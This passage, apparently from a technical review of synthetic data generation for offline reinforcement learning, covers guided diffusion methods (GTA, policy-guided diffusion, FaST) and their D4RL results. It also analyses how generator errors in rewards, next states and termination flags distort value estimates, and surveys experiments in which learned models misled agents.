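At μ = 0.1, α made no difference, and from μ = 0.5 upwards, changing μ hardly mattered. The noise schedule probably explains both. If GTA spaces its noise levels as Karras and colleagues recommend, then for data with a standard deviation of 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 at μ = 0.1, 0.17 at μ = 0.25 and 2.5 at μ = 0.5. Guidance could then change almost nothing at μ = 0.1, and at μ = 0.5 the noise would already hide most of the original. The table also shows that a low μ limits the effect of a high α. Doubling the requested return gave the best result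 of the values tested at μ = 0.25, but with more noise it scored about 4 points lower than α = 1.5.

Adding too much noise can lower scores or make training unstable. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, which already contain very good segments, scores were highest at μ = 0.25 and fell above that. On Walker2d, μ = 1 made training unstable because the edited segments lost the information about where episodes end. GTA has no termination flag and instead subtracts 100 from the reward of each terminal transition, so heavy editing can remove the only sign of a fall.

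GTA's transitions had higher true reward and greater novelty than SynthER's on all nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets. Their dynamics error was lower on six, including all three Hopper datasets, where it was lower by about 90 percent or more. It was higher on HalfCheetah medium and on two Walker2d datasets. On Walker2d medium-expert, GTA's error was 3.49, about double SynthER's 1.73. Most of SynthER's error there may not come from the generator, since recorded transitions with a tiny amount of noise added to the state scored 1.63 on the same test. Subtracting 1.63 from both leaves an error of 1.86 for GTA and 0.10 for SynthER.

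Generating segments of several steps helped keep the steered transitions plausible. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the dynamics error was at most a fifth of that with single-step segments, and TD3+BC scored 21 percent higher. Huang and colleagues found no such penalty for steering single transitions, but they tested a different robot and network.

Learners also scored higher with GTA's data. TD3+BC averaged 76.9 with real data, 78.6 with SynthER and 84.6 with GTA, while IQL averaged 78.5, 82.0 and 86.1. A third of TD3+BC's gain over real data came from Hopper's medium-replay dataset. MCQ, a less pessimistic relative of CQL, gained only 1.4 points, but it already scored 84.5 with real data. For each environment, *GTA* chose among several options for μ, α, the segment length and the scheme for picking high-return segments. A user without a simulator could not make these choices by comparing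 scores.

In the mazes, the nine published IQL scores average 52.0 with real data, 37.0 with SynthER and 59.2 with GTA. The comparison with SynthER is doubtful because Qing and colleagues found that SynthER helped IQL in the mazes, so GTA's 7-point gain over real data is the safer measure.

Because GTA starts from recorded segments, a user can also choose which ones to edit. In one test, *GTA* mixed 10,000 expert transitions from HalfCheetah with about 200,000 from the medium-replay dataset. TD3+BC scored 42.7 on the mixture. Copying the expert transitions many times lowered this to 29.2, but training GTA on the whole mixture and editing only the expert segments raised it to 69.3. Training the generator on only the expert transitions gave 36.3, so the weaker data evidently helped it model how the robot moves. With 20,000 expert transitions the score was 59.5, but the standard deviation of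 17.7 makes the drop from 69.3 hard to interpret.

### Policy-guided diffusion

High-return transitions may still show actions that the target policy would not choose. Policy-guided diffusion steers towards the target policy itself. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, start from the probability of a trajectory τ under that policy:

p_target(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ π_target(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

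The product runs over the steps of the trajectory. Multiplying and dividing each factor by the behavior policy's probability for the same action, π_off(aₜ | sₜ), gives

p_target(τ) = p_off(τ) ∏ [π_target(aₜ | sₜ) / π_off(aₜ | sₜ)]

The starting state and the dynamics do not depend on the policy, so they are the same on both sides and are already included in p_off(τ), the distribution of recorded trajectories, which a diffusion model can learn. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, which measures how likely the target policy is to take an action relative to the behavior policy.

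One could generate ordinary trajectories and weight each by its product of ratios, but such products vary wildly. A ratio of 3 at each of 16 steps multiplies to 43 million, so a handful of trajectories would dominate the dataset. Guidance moves the trajectories instead of weighting them. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log p_target(τ) = ∇ log p_off(τ) + Σ ∇ log π_target(aₜ | sₜ) − Σ ∇ log π_off(aₜ | sₜ)

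The denoiser supplies the first term and the current policy the second. The method drops the last term because offline learners usually don't know the behavior policy. What remains, with a weight λ on the policy's term, is the score of a different distribution, proportional to

p_off(τ) ∏ π_target(aₜ | sₜ)^λ

At λ = 1 this equals p_target(τ) ∏ π_off(aₜ | sₜ). The behavior policy's probabilities remain in the product, so a trajectory is likely only if both policies would plausibly take its actions.

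Suppose that in some state the behavior policy's actions center on 0 and the target policy's on 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The full formula produces actions centered on 0.6. Without the last term, the generated actions center on 0.3 at λ = 1 and on 0.48 at λ = 4. The center approaches 0.6 as λ grows but never reaches it. An action with zero probability in the recorded data still has zero probability for every λ.

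Jackson and colleagues regard this tie to the behavior policy as useful. Offline learners normally constrain the policy to stay near the data, but here the constraint applies to the synthetic data instead. Jackson and colleagues also suggest restoring the missing term by training a network to imitate the behavior policy.

The sampler departs from the formula in several ways. The derivation holds only as the noise approaches zero. The method changes only the actions directly, and the denoiser then adjusts the states to match. It evaluates the policy on the denoiser's estimate of the clean trajectory, where the policy's output is more reliable than on noisy states, and it scales the gradient to a fixed length. For TD3+BC, whose policy outputs a single action, it treats the policy as a Gaussian around that action with a standard deviation of 1. This provides the gradient that PolyGRAD would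 need to work with TD3+BC, but the λ in the code no longer corresponds exactly to the exponent in the formula.

Jackson and colleagues regenerated the data as the policy changed. They produced 16,384 trajectories of 16 steps, trained the learner on them for 250,000 steps, and repeated this four times. The table shows average D4RL scores over nine locomotion datasets (from the random, medium and medium-replay tiers) and three Maze2D layouts.

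| Tasks | Learner | Real data | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locomotion | TD3+BC | 44.5 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| locomotion | IQL | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Maze2D | TD3+BC | 73.1 | 50.4 | 99.0 |
| Maze2D | IQL | 44.0 | 33.2 | 49.7 |

TD3+BC's locomotion score was 11.2 percent higher with guided synthetic data than with real data. The gain came from guidance, because the same diffusion models without it did worse than real data. But three-quarters of the gain comes from Hopper's medium-replay dataset, where the score went from 58.6 to 91.9, and most of the rest comes from HalfCheetah's random dataset. The changes on the other seven datasets nearly cancel out. The maze averages are also higher but noisy, with a standard error of 14.5 for TD3+BC across four runs.

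The same paper compared the dynamics error of policy-guided diffusion with that of PETS, an ensemble of one-step networks that predict a distribution over the next state. Both models were trained on HalfCheetah's medium data, then generated 16-step trajectories for policies trained on random, medium and expert data. At λ = 1, the actions generated by policy-guided diffusion were about as likely under the target policy as those from PETS. Dynamics error, measured by replaying the actions in the simulator, was significantly lower for the diffusion model with all three policies. It also stayed about the same across the policies, while the error of PETS grew for the random and expert policies, whose actions differ most from the data.

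This supports the claim that guidance can change the actions without badly distorting the dynamics, at least on one robot. It doesn't show that diffusion beats one-step models as people normally use them, since offline methods usually stop those models' rollouts after five steps or fewer, before most of the error builds up.

### FaST: choosing the best of ten actions

FaST can steer without guidance because it has a separate model of the action given the state. It first trains IQL's value networks on the real dataset and defines the estimated advantage of an action as

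A(s, a) = min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − V(s)

Q₁ and Q₂ are separately trained value networks, and taking the smaller estimate guards against overestimation. A positive advantage means the action is estimated to be better than the dataset's usual action in that state.

For each generated state, best-of-10 selection draws ten actions from the action model and keeps the one with the highest estimated advantage. The other models then generate the next state, reward and termination flag for that action. This leaves the distribution of the states s unchanged and requires no retraining.

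*FaST* compared this with a filter that works for any generator. The filter draws five million complete transitions and keeps the one million with the highest estimated advantage. Rejecting a transition discards its state as well as its action, so the filter can leave few samples in whole regions of the state space.

On the medium and medium-replay datasets, best-of-10 data beat real data in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and learner. The average gain over all 12 was 8.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the filter. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, where untargeted generators had stayed near 48, TD3+BC reached 53.0 and IQL 52.5 with best-of-10 data. The largest gain was 28.4 points, for TD3+BC on Hopper's medium-replay data, and the only loss was 0.9 points, for IQL on Walker2d's medium data. The median gain was over 6 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on one dataset.

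Preserving the states seems to matter more than maximizing the estimated advantage. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the filtered transitions had a higher average estimated advantage than the best-of-10 transitions (2.53 versus 1.15), but IQL scored lower with them (77.0 versus 93.8). Adding the filter to best-of-10 selection did not help on Walker2d's medium-replay data, the only dataset on which *FaST* tested the combination.

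The filter worked better on SynthER's output. It improved both learners' scores on all three medium-replay datasets and raised TD3+BC on Hopper from 62.1 to 99.7, above best-of-10's 90.8. Best-of-10 did better on HalfCheetah, and the two were close on Walker2d. They differ more in computation, because the filter needs five complete transitions for every one it keeps, which takes hours with SynthER, whereas best-of-10 repeats only the fast action step. Ten candidates may be more than necessary. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, TD3+BC scored 79.1 with one candidate, 90.0 with five, 90.7 with ten and 91.2 with twenty.

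### When the advantage estimate picks the wrong actions

On medium-expert data, both ways of selecting by advantage could fail badly.

| Medium-expert dataset | Learner | Real data | FaST | Top 20 percent | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 88.6 | 82.0 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 93.1 | 92.9 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 99.1 | 102.4 | 109.1 | 102.2 |
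| Hopper | IQL | 79.9 | 101.5 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| Walker2d | TD3+BC | 110.4 | 110.0 | 111.8 | 112.6 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 111.6 | 111.4 | 112.6 | 113.9 |

In each collapse, the filter and best-of-10 ended at about the same low level, even though only the filter discards states. *FaST* therefore attributes the collapses to the advantage estimate, which both methods use. Its hypothesis, called mode dilution, is that a value function fitted to a mixture of mediocre and expert records can rank the mediocre policy's actions above the expert's in states that both visit. Selection would then remove the behavior most worth imitating. IQL's scores of about 70 on HalfCheetah fit this hypothesis, as they fall between the 48 typical of medium data and the 93 of the full mixture.

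The hypothesis needs a further step to explain best-of-10. All ten candidates share the same state and therefore the same V(s), so only Q can misrank them. Dilution could still affect Q through its training target, r + γV(s'). If V(s') reflects a mix of expert and mediocre continuations, Q will be too low for an expert action that leads to high returns only when the expert's later actions follow it.

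Estimation error could also produce the collapse. When the ten candidates in a state are about equally good, the selected candidate is the one whose value the network overestimates most. If the errors are normal and independent, that overestimate averages 1.5 standard deviations. An expert's actions may differ little in quality, so errors could determine the choice more often in expert data than in mediocre data. A test on expert data alone would help separate the explanations, because it would remove the mixture but keep the estimation error.

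Neither explanation accounts for the whole table. Walker2d's mixture caused no trouble, and on Hopper TD3+BC reached 102.2 with best-of-10 data while IQL got 44.2. The selected transitions must therefore have contained enough information for a good policy, at least for a learner that uses them as TD3+BC does. *FaST* recommends selecting by advantage only on medium and medium-replay data, so a user with logs of unknown origin would first have to find out whether the logs mix policies of very different skill.

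With GTA, IQL's score on medium-expert data rose from 94.6 to 95.3 on HalfCheetah and from 91.7 to 107.8 on Hopper. GTA derives its condition from the actual returns of recorded trajectories, so an inaccurate value network cannot steer generation towards worse actions.

### The price of leaving the data

Conditioning on returns favors lucky outcomes, and so does HIPODE's selection of next states by value. Suppose a push moves a cart forward only half the time, and only movement earns a reward. A generator conditioned on a high return will generate transitions in which the push almost always succeeds, even if it has learned the data perfectly. Best-of-10 selection avoids this because it fixes the action before the next-state model predicts the outcome.

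To be useful, all of these methods must shift the generator's output towards transitions that are rare in the dataset. High-return behavior is rare in a mediocre dataset, and a target policy that has improved on the behavior policy takes actions the dataset seldom contains. The generator has the fewest examples of these transitions to learn from, so steering produces the most samples where the generated next states and rewards are least reliable.

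Best-of-N selection strictly limits this drift, because the chance that at least one of N draws falls in some region is at most N times the chance for a single draw. With ten candidates, no kind of action can become more than ten times as common in a given state as it is under the action model. Selection still changes the inputs to the later models, and *FaST* lists the shift towards high-advantage actions among its limitations. GTA limits drift through what remains of a real segment after noise is added, and policy-guided diffusion does so through the behavior policy's probabilities. Classifier-free guidance from pure noise has no comparable limit on how far a large w or an extreme request can push a sample.

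Even restrained steering can leave some bad samples. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers trajectories towards both high returns and the dynamics of a target environment, but warns that some may fit those dynamics poorly. It first uses a learned measure to keep the trajectories that best match the target dynamics, then selects among them for high predicted return. Selecting by predicted return alone could favor errors, because a trajectory with an impossible step that appears to earn a large reward would rank near the top.

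## How a wrong transition becomes a wrong value estimate

A generated transition can be wrong in several ways, and some do far more harm than others. To separate them, split the generator's distribution into three factors:

p(s, a, r, s', d) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(r, s', d | s, a)

In a real dataset, the first two factors depend on who collected the data, while the third depends only on the environment. The same split applies to any generator's output, even if the generator produces the whole tuple at once. If each entry looks plausible but the outcome doesn't fit the action, the error is in the third factor.

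### Wrong frequencies and wrong outcomes

Errors in p(s) and p(a | s) change how often each pair (s, a) appears. The Bellman target for a pair is an average over the outcomes recorded for it, so doubling the number of records leaves the target unchanged. A learner with a separate table entry for every pair would therefore reach the same values. But a neural network shares its parameters among all pairs, so it fits the common ones better at the expense of the rare ones. If the generator stops producing a pair, the network has to extrapolate its value from other pairs, as it does for any untried action.

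How often each action appears in the data matters more to algorithms that treat the recorded actions as a guide. TD3+BC includes a cloning term that penalizes the policy for leaving the recorded actions, which pulls it towards the average action in the data. If the behavior policy pushes the cart by 0.10 on average and the generated pushes average 0.15, the policy imitates 0.15, even if every generated outcome is correct. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) also uses this cloning term. IQL's state value depends on action frequencies too. Suppose two recorded actions have Q-values of 10 and 0. At an expectile of 0.7, the state value is 7 if both are equally common, but 2.1 if the generator produces the better one only 10 percent of the time.

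Errors in the third factor change the Bellman equation, because the target averages over the generator's outcomes instead of the environment's. More samples or longer training only bring the learner closer to the wrong solution.

An impossible state does more harm as the next state s' in a transition than as the starting state s. A false value learned for s matters only if the network generalizes it to real states, whereas the value of s' is used in the target for a real state. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call such values hallucinated, because training may never have updated them. Real states can cause the same problem if they appear only at the end of short model rollouts. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

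### False rewards

An error in the reward shifts the target by the same amount, and its total effect on the value depends on how often the policy takes that step. An error of 0.01 on a step that the policy takes once adds at most 0.01 to the value. If the policy repeats the step forever, the errors sum to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99. Random errors that average zero for a given state-action pair mostly cancel out in its target, but systematic errors do not.

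Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found a systematic error in MBPO, an algorithm that trains an agent on real transitions mixed with predictions from a learned model while the agent keeps collecting data. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that has to stand, with rewards between 0 and 1. A single network predicted both the change in state and the reward, and the difference in scale between the two kept it from learning the reward, so its reward predictions clustered near zero. Since synthetic transitions made up most of each training batch, the critic's value estimates were far too low, and the policy never did better than a random one. Rescaling each predicted quantity separately nearly eliminated the reward error, and the agent began to learn. SynthER already rescales its continuous entries, which should protect it from this failure.

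Offline learners can be insensitive to false rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Several standard algorithms, including IQL and CQL, still often learned good policies, and a few did better than with the true rewards. This happens because pessimistic algorithms keep the policy near recorded states, and many datasets contain little data from after something goes wrong. In Hopper, for example, a fall ends the episode, so a policy that keeps to the recorded states stays upright.

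This protection may not carry over to synthetic data. The experiments changed only the rewards, whereas a generator can also get the next states and episode endings wrong. Li and colleagues warn that broader coverage can make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards, and broader coverage is one of the main reasons to generate transitions. Their result also makes D4RL scores a weaker test of generated rewards, since a policy can score well even if the rewards are wrong.

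### Missing and false terminations

The target at a true termination should be the reward alone (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*). If a generated transition ends in a fall but lacks the termination flag, its target is therefore wrong by γV(s'). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this error can be as large as 99, while a false reward in the same range shifts the target by at most 1.

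A fallen robot appears in the real data only as the next state s' of a terminal transition, so the network never learns to estimate its value. The termination flag d normally keeps that value out of the target, because the factor (1 − d) is zero when d = 1. If a synthetic transition is missing the flag, the target includes the untrained estimate.

Whether a wrong termination flag makes the value estimate too high or too low depends on the sign of the rewards. The value after termination is usually set to zero, which is lower than the value of continuing if rewards are positive and higher if they are negative. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes setting this value deliberately low so that termination isn't valued above continuing. A walking robot earns rewards while it is upright, so a missing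 flag makes the estimated value of a fall too high. If instead every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, a missing flag makes the estimated value of reaching the goal too low, and a false flag elsewhere makes the estimated value of ending early too high.

False termination flags act like a smaller discount factor. A robot that never falls and earns a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If 1 percent of its generated transitions wrongly end the episode, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the estimated value drops to about 50.

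Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, measured how much the termination flag matters. Their method trains on rollouts from a learned model and deliberately keeps its value estimates low. Its success rates on eight AntMaze datasets totaled 461.8 with the environment's true termination rule and 232.6 with a learned one. Most of the drop came from the four datasets labeled "diverse", whose total fell from 233.2 to 66.8. Cautious value estimates evidently did not make up for wrong flags, and a tuple generator has to learn the termination rule from data or leave it out.

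### A bound on the value error

These one-step errors lead to a bound on the value of a whole policy. Fix a policy, and let V be its true value and V̂ its value in the decision process that the generated data imply. Suppose that for every state and action:

- the expected reward is wrong by at most ε_R;
- the next-state distribution P̂ differs from the true distribution P by at most ε_T in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of outcomes.

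Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, so values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ). The end of an episode counts as a transition to a state where every later reward is zero, so ε_T includes errors in the termination flag.

Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = E[r̂ − r] + γ(E_P̂[V] − E_P[V]) + γE_P̂[V̂ − V]

The first term is at most ε_R. In the second, the generator moves at most a share ε_T of the probability to the wrong states, and each move changes the value by at most Rmax/(1 − γ). The third is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value error in any state. Therefore

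Δ ≤ ε_R + γRmax ε_T/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γRmax ε_T/(1 − γ)²

This result is called the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and errors of 1 percent, the reward term is 1 and the transition term is 99. Their sum, 100, is also the largest possible value, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose. The derivation lets the generator misplace a fresh 1 percent of the probability at every step, so after more than 100 steps it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact, at least a share (1 − ε_T)ᵗ is still in the right place after t steps, which is 37 percent after 100 steps. Using this, they prove a tighter bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

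Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T))

The table compares the two at γ = 0.99 with no reward error.

| Transition error | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The bound cannot be made smaller under the same assumptions, because the robot with 1 percent false terminations, whose value fell from 100 to about 50, reaches it exactly.

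Both bounds also assume the largest error in every state. The bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the transition error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, so errors elsewhere do not affect it. Its constant is twice the one above, but the smaller constant is enough for non-negative rewards. However, training a generator keeps errors small on average over the dataset, and the target policy may spend its time in other states.

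### Small misses in nearly deterministic physics

Total variation does not account for how far apart two outcomes are. If a push takes the cart to 0.7000 and the generator puts it at 0.7001, the two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation is 1, the same as if the generator had put the cart at the far end of the track. Even the tight bound then allows an error of 99. Because D4RL's robots are nearly deterministic, almost every generated next state has this problem.

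*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the cart, this distance is 0.0001.

A small distance guarantees a small value error only if nearby states have similar values. Suppose V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the generated next-state distribution is always within a Wasserstein distance W of the true one. The middle term in the derivation is then at most γLW, and the bound becomes

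Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γLW/(1 − γ)

Suppose the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, and states one unit apart are at most K units apart a step later. Then L is at most K_R/(1 − γK) if γK < 1. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives the same bound for the optimal value function.

For the cart, with K_R = 1, K = 1 and γ = 0.99, L is 100 and the bound is 0.99 instead of 99. If states drew closer together over time, with K = 0.9, the bound would be 0.09. With K = 1.02, γK exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related bound for deterministic transitions using the ordinary distance between predicted and true next states, which is close to what most papers measure as dynamics error. This bound's constant also grows as the policy's actions change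 more sharply between neighboring states.

Value can change abruptly where a robot falls or meets a wall. A robot whose height is just above the simulator's limit may have a value near 100, while one just below it has a value of 0, so a tiny error in height can cause a large error in value. Interpolated transitions have the same problem. Gao and colleagues show that the error bound for these transitions grows with the distance between the original records, so their method mixes only neighbors, but two neighbors can lie on opposite sides of a thin wall.

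A large prediction error can be harmless. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still assigns every policy the right value.

### A worked example

In state A, an agent can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or a risky action, which gives a reward of 0 and always leads to C, where it receives no further reward. A third state, B, has a value of 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the risky action has a value of 0.

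Suppose a share p of the generated risky transitions lead to B instead of C. B is a real state and the learner knows its correct value, so only the link from A to B is false. The estimated value of the risky action is

0 + 0.9 × (p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0) = 90p

Above p = 1/9, the risky action's estimated value exceeds the safe action's value of 10. At p = 0.15, the estimate is 13.5, but a policy that takes the risky action earns 0. The safe action's estimate also rises, from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 13.5 = 13.15, because it leads back to A, whose estimated value is now 13.5.

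A small increase in p can reduce the agent's return from 10 to 0. At p = 0.11, the risky action has an estimated value of 9.9, so the agent takes the safe action and earns 10. At p = 0.12, the estimate rises to 10.8, so the agent takes the risky action and earns nothing.

Very few records need to be wrong to distort a value estimate. If 1,000 of 100,000 records are risky transitions and p = 0.15, only 150 records are false, or 0.15 percent of the data. The overall share of next states equal to B is then too high by 0.0015. In tests by Lu and colleagues, SynthER's samples trained good policies with a larger average gap of 0.011 between real and synthetic columns. Among the risky transitions alone, however, the share of next states equal to B is too high by 0.15, a hundred times the overall error.

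In the example, if B gives a reward of 10 per step, Rmax is 10, and the original bound for a policy that takes the risk is 0.9 × 10 × 0.15/0.01 = 135. The actual error is 13.5. The bound is ten times too large because it applies the same error to every step, while this policy encounters that error only once. Averaging the error over the policy's visits and using the smaller constant gives a bound of exactly 13.5.

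Offline algorithms resist such an error to different degrees. Suppose all the records start in A, and a TD3+BC policy chooses between the safe action, coded as 0, and the risky one, coded as 1. While the policy plays safe, the safe action has a Q-value of 10 and the risky one 13.5, and λ is about 2.5/10 = 0.25. Switching would raise the value term by 0.25 × 3.5, or about 0.88, but it would also raise the average cloning penalty from 0.01 to 0.99, so the policy stays safe. If steering made the risky action 10 percent of the records, the penalty would rise only from 0.1 to 0.9, and the policy would switch. Wrong action frequencies can therefore remove the protection that the cloning penalty gives against wrong outcomes. Best-of-10 selection could raise the risky action's share of the records by almost as much.

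IQL avoids unrecorded actions, but the risky action is recorded. With an expectile of 0.7 and 1 percent risky actions, the false records raise V(A) only from 9.6 to 10.7. The risky action's Q-value is still 2.8 above V(A), so the policy gives that action extra weight when imitating the data.

Park and Lee found false links like this one in learned models. In the medium-sized AntMaze, some states lie close together on opposite sides of a wall. All of their learned models predicted that the robot could pass through the wall, and the agent planned impossible shortcuts. In the locomotion tasks, the models sometimes predicted that the robot would keep moving forward when it would have fallen. Scores that had been high during training then suddenly dropped to zero.

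### Why maximization makes the errors one-sided

A generator's errors can cancel out when the policy is fixed. Suppose the agent in A has two risky actions. Each really leads to B 10 percent of the time, so each is worth 9. In the generated data, the first leads to B 15 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, so their estimated values are 13.5 and 4.5. The estimate for a policy that picks between them at random is still correct, at 9. But a learner that maximizes picks the first, expects 13.5 and earns 9, which is less than the 10 it could have earned by playing safe.

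The same holds for whole policies. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one that looks best in the generated data. Then V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) and V(π*) ≥ V(π̂). Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − V(π*)

Value estimates from the generated data therefore exceed the chosen policy's true value by at least as much as they exceed the best policy's. If the estimate for the best policy is correct, any error in the estimate for the chosen policy must be an overestimate.

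Lobel and Parr use a similar argument to bound the return lost by choosing the wrong policy:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The loss is thus at most twice the value-error bound. In the worked example at p = 0.15, the first bracket is 0 because the value of the always-safe policy estimated from the data is correct. The second bracket is 13.5, and the actual loss is 10.

When model errors vary between actions, the learner tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Maximization could not have this effect with the near-zero rewards in MBPO, because they lowered the value of every action. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest value error is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the model's one-step error as the reward. They use such an adversarial policy to decide where to improve a simulator, which reduced prediction error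 in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Choosing new data this way requires access to the real environment, which an offline learner lacks.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that overestimates persist without new data. Many offline methods therefore subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards. In the worked example, the 150 false records remain 15 percent of the risky transitions for an offline learner. An agent that could still act would return to the safe action after about 350 failures, when those records would make up only a ninth of all risky transitions.

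## Experiments in which model-generated data misled the learner

In the worked example, a few false records made a losing action look better than a safe one. Agents trained on data from learned models have made the same mistake in practice. Sometimes the model predicted false outcomes, and sometimes the outcomes were correct but the learner bootstrapped from states whose values it had never trained.

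### A high score that existed only in the model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of Take Cover, a scenario from the Doom-based test environment VizDoom. Monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room, and the agent moves sideways to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

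Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. A variational autoencoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small linear controller on these predictions alone. In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also received the recurrent network's internal memory as an input, which made such loopholes easier to find.

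The recurrent network is a mixture density network, and a temperature τ controls how randomly it samples from the possible next frames. The program divides the logarithms of their probabilities by τ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a fireball has a 5 percent chance of appearing at τ = 1, it has a 7 percent chance at τ = 1.15 and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance at τ = 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

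| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| random policy | | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. At τ = 0.1, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored near the maximum, so training taught the controller nothing about dodging.

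Scores in the model would have been a bad guide for choosing a temperature, because the two temperatures that gave the highest scores there gave the two lowest in the real game. The temperature that gave the best real score, 1.15, made the model harder than the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it only by testing agents in the real game.

This agent had no value function. An evolution strategy set its parameters by trying many versions of the controller and refining the ones that survived longest. False outcomes were therefore enough to mislead the agent without any bootstrapping.

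Researchers who train robot policies inside video models report the same danger. *WoVR* (2026) reports that prediction errors accumulate as the policy and the model respond to each other, and that the policy can exploit these errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds that falsely predicted images can bias the rewards. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model that stays fixed while the policy changes is especially vulnerable, because it fails most often on the states that the new policy visits.

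### Updating real states towards simulated ones

Aminmansour and colleagues studied the role of bootstrapping. Under their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, an agent learns worse control when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated states, whose values real experience may never have corrected.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared four variants of Dyna, the method that mixes real experience with model predictions. The variants differed in whether the model simulated forward or backward from a real state, and in whether the update bootstrapped after one step or first added up the rewards along the whole simulated path. With a backward model and multi-step updates, the path always ends in a real state, so the agent never bootstraps from a simulated one. They also ran a backward one-step version that stopped after a single simulated step, which also avoids bootstrapping from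 simulated states.

The first test was Borderworld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the center. The agent can never enter the cells along the border. The model's only error was to allow moves into and within the border. Every value started at 1, so the border looked attractive.

| Simulation | Update | Do real states bootstrap from simulated ones? | Result in Borderworld |
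|---|---|---|---|
| forward | one-step | yes | stalled |
| forward | multi-step | yes | stalled |
| backward, several steps | one-step | yes, when the path re-enters real cells | stalled |
| backward, single step | one-step | no | learned |
| backward, several steps | multi-step | no | learned |

The agents that stalled had learned high values for the cells next to the border, and they kept trying to walk into the border instead of heading for the goal. With one-step updates, planning gradually lowered the false values of the border cells, but too slowly for the agents to recover within 250,000 steps.

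Aminmansour and colleagues built Borderworld to trigger the problem, so they also ran the variants on three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 samples. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants that can update real states towards simulated ones did worse than Q-learning without a model. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, only the forward multi-step variant failed to beat Q-learning. The backward multi-step variant did best on all three tasks.

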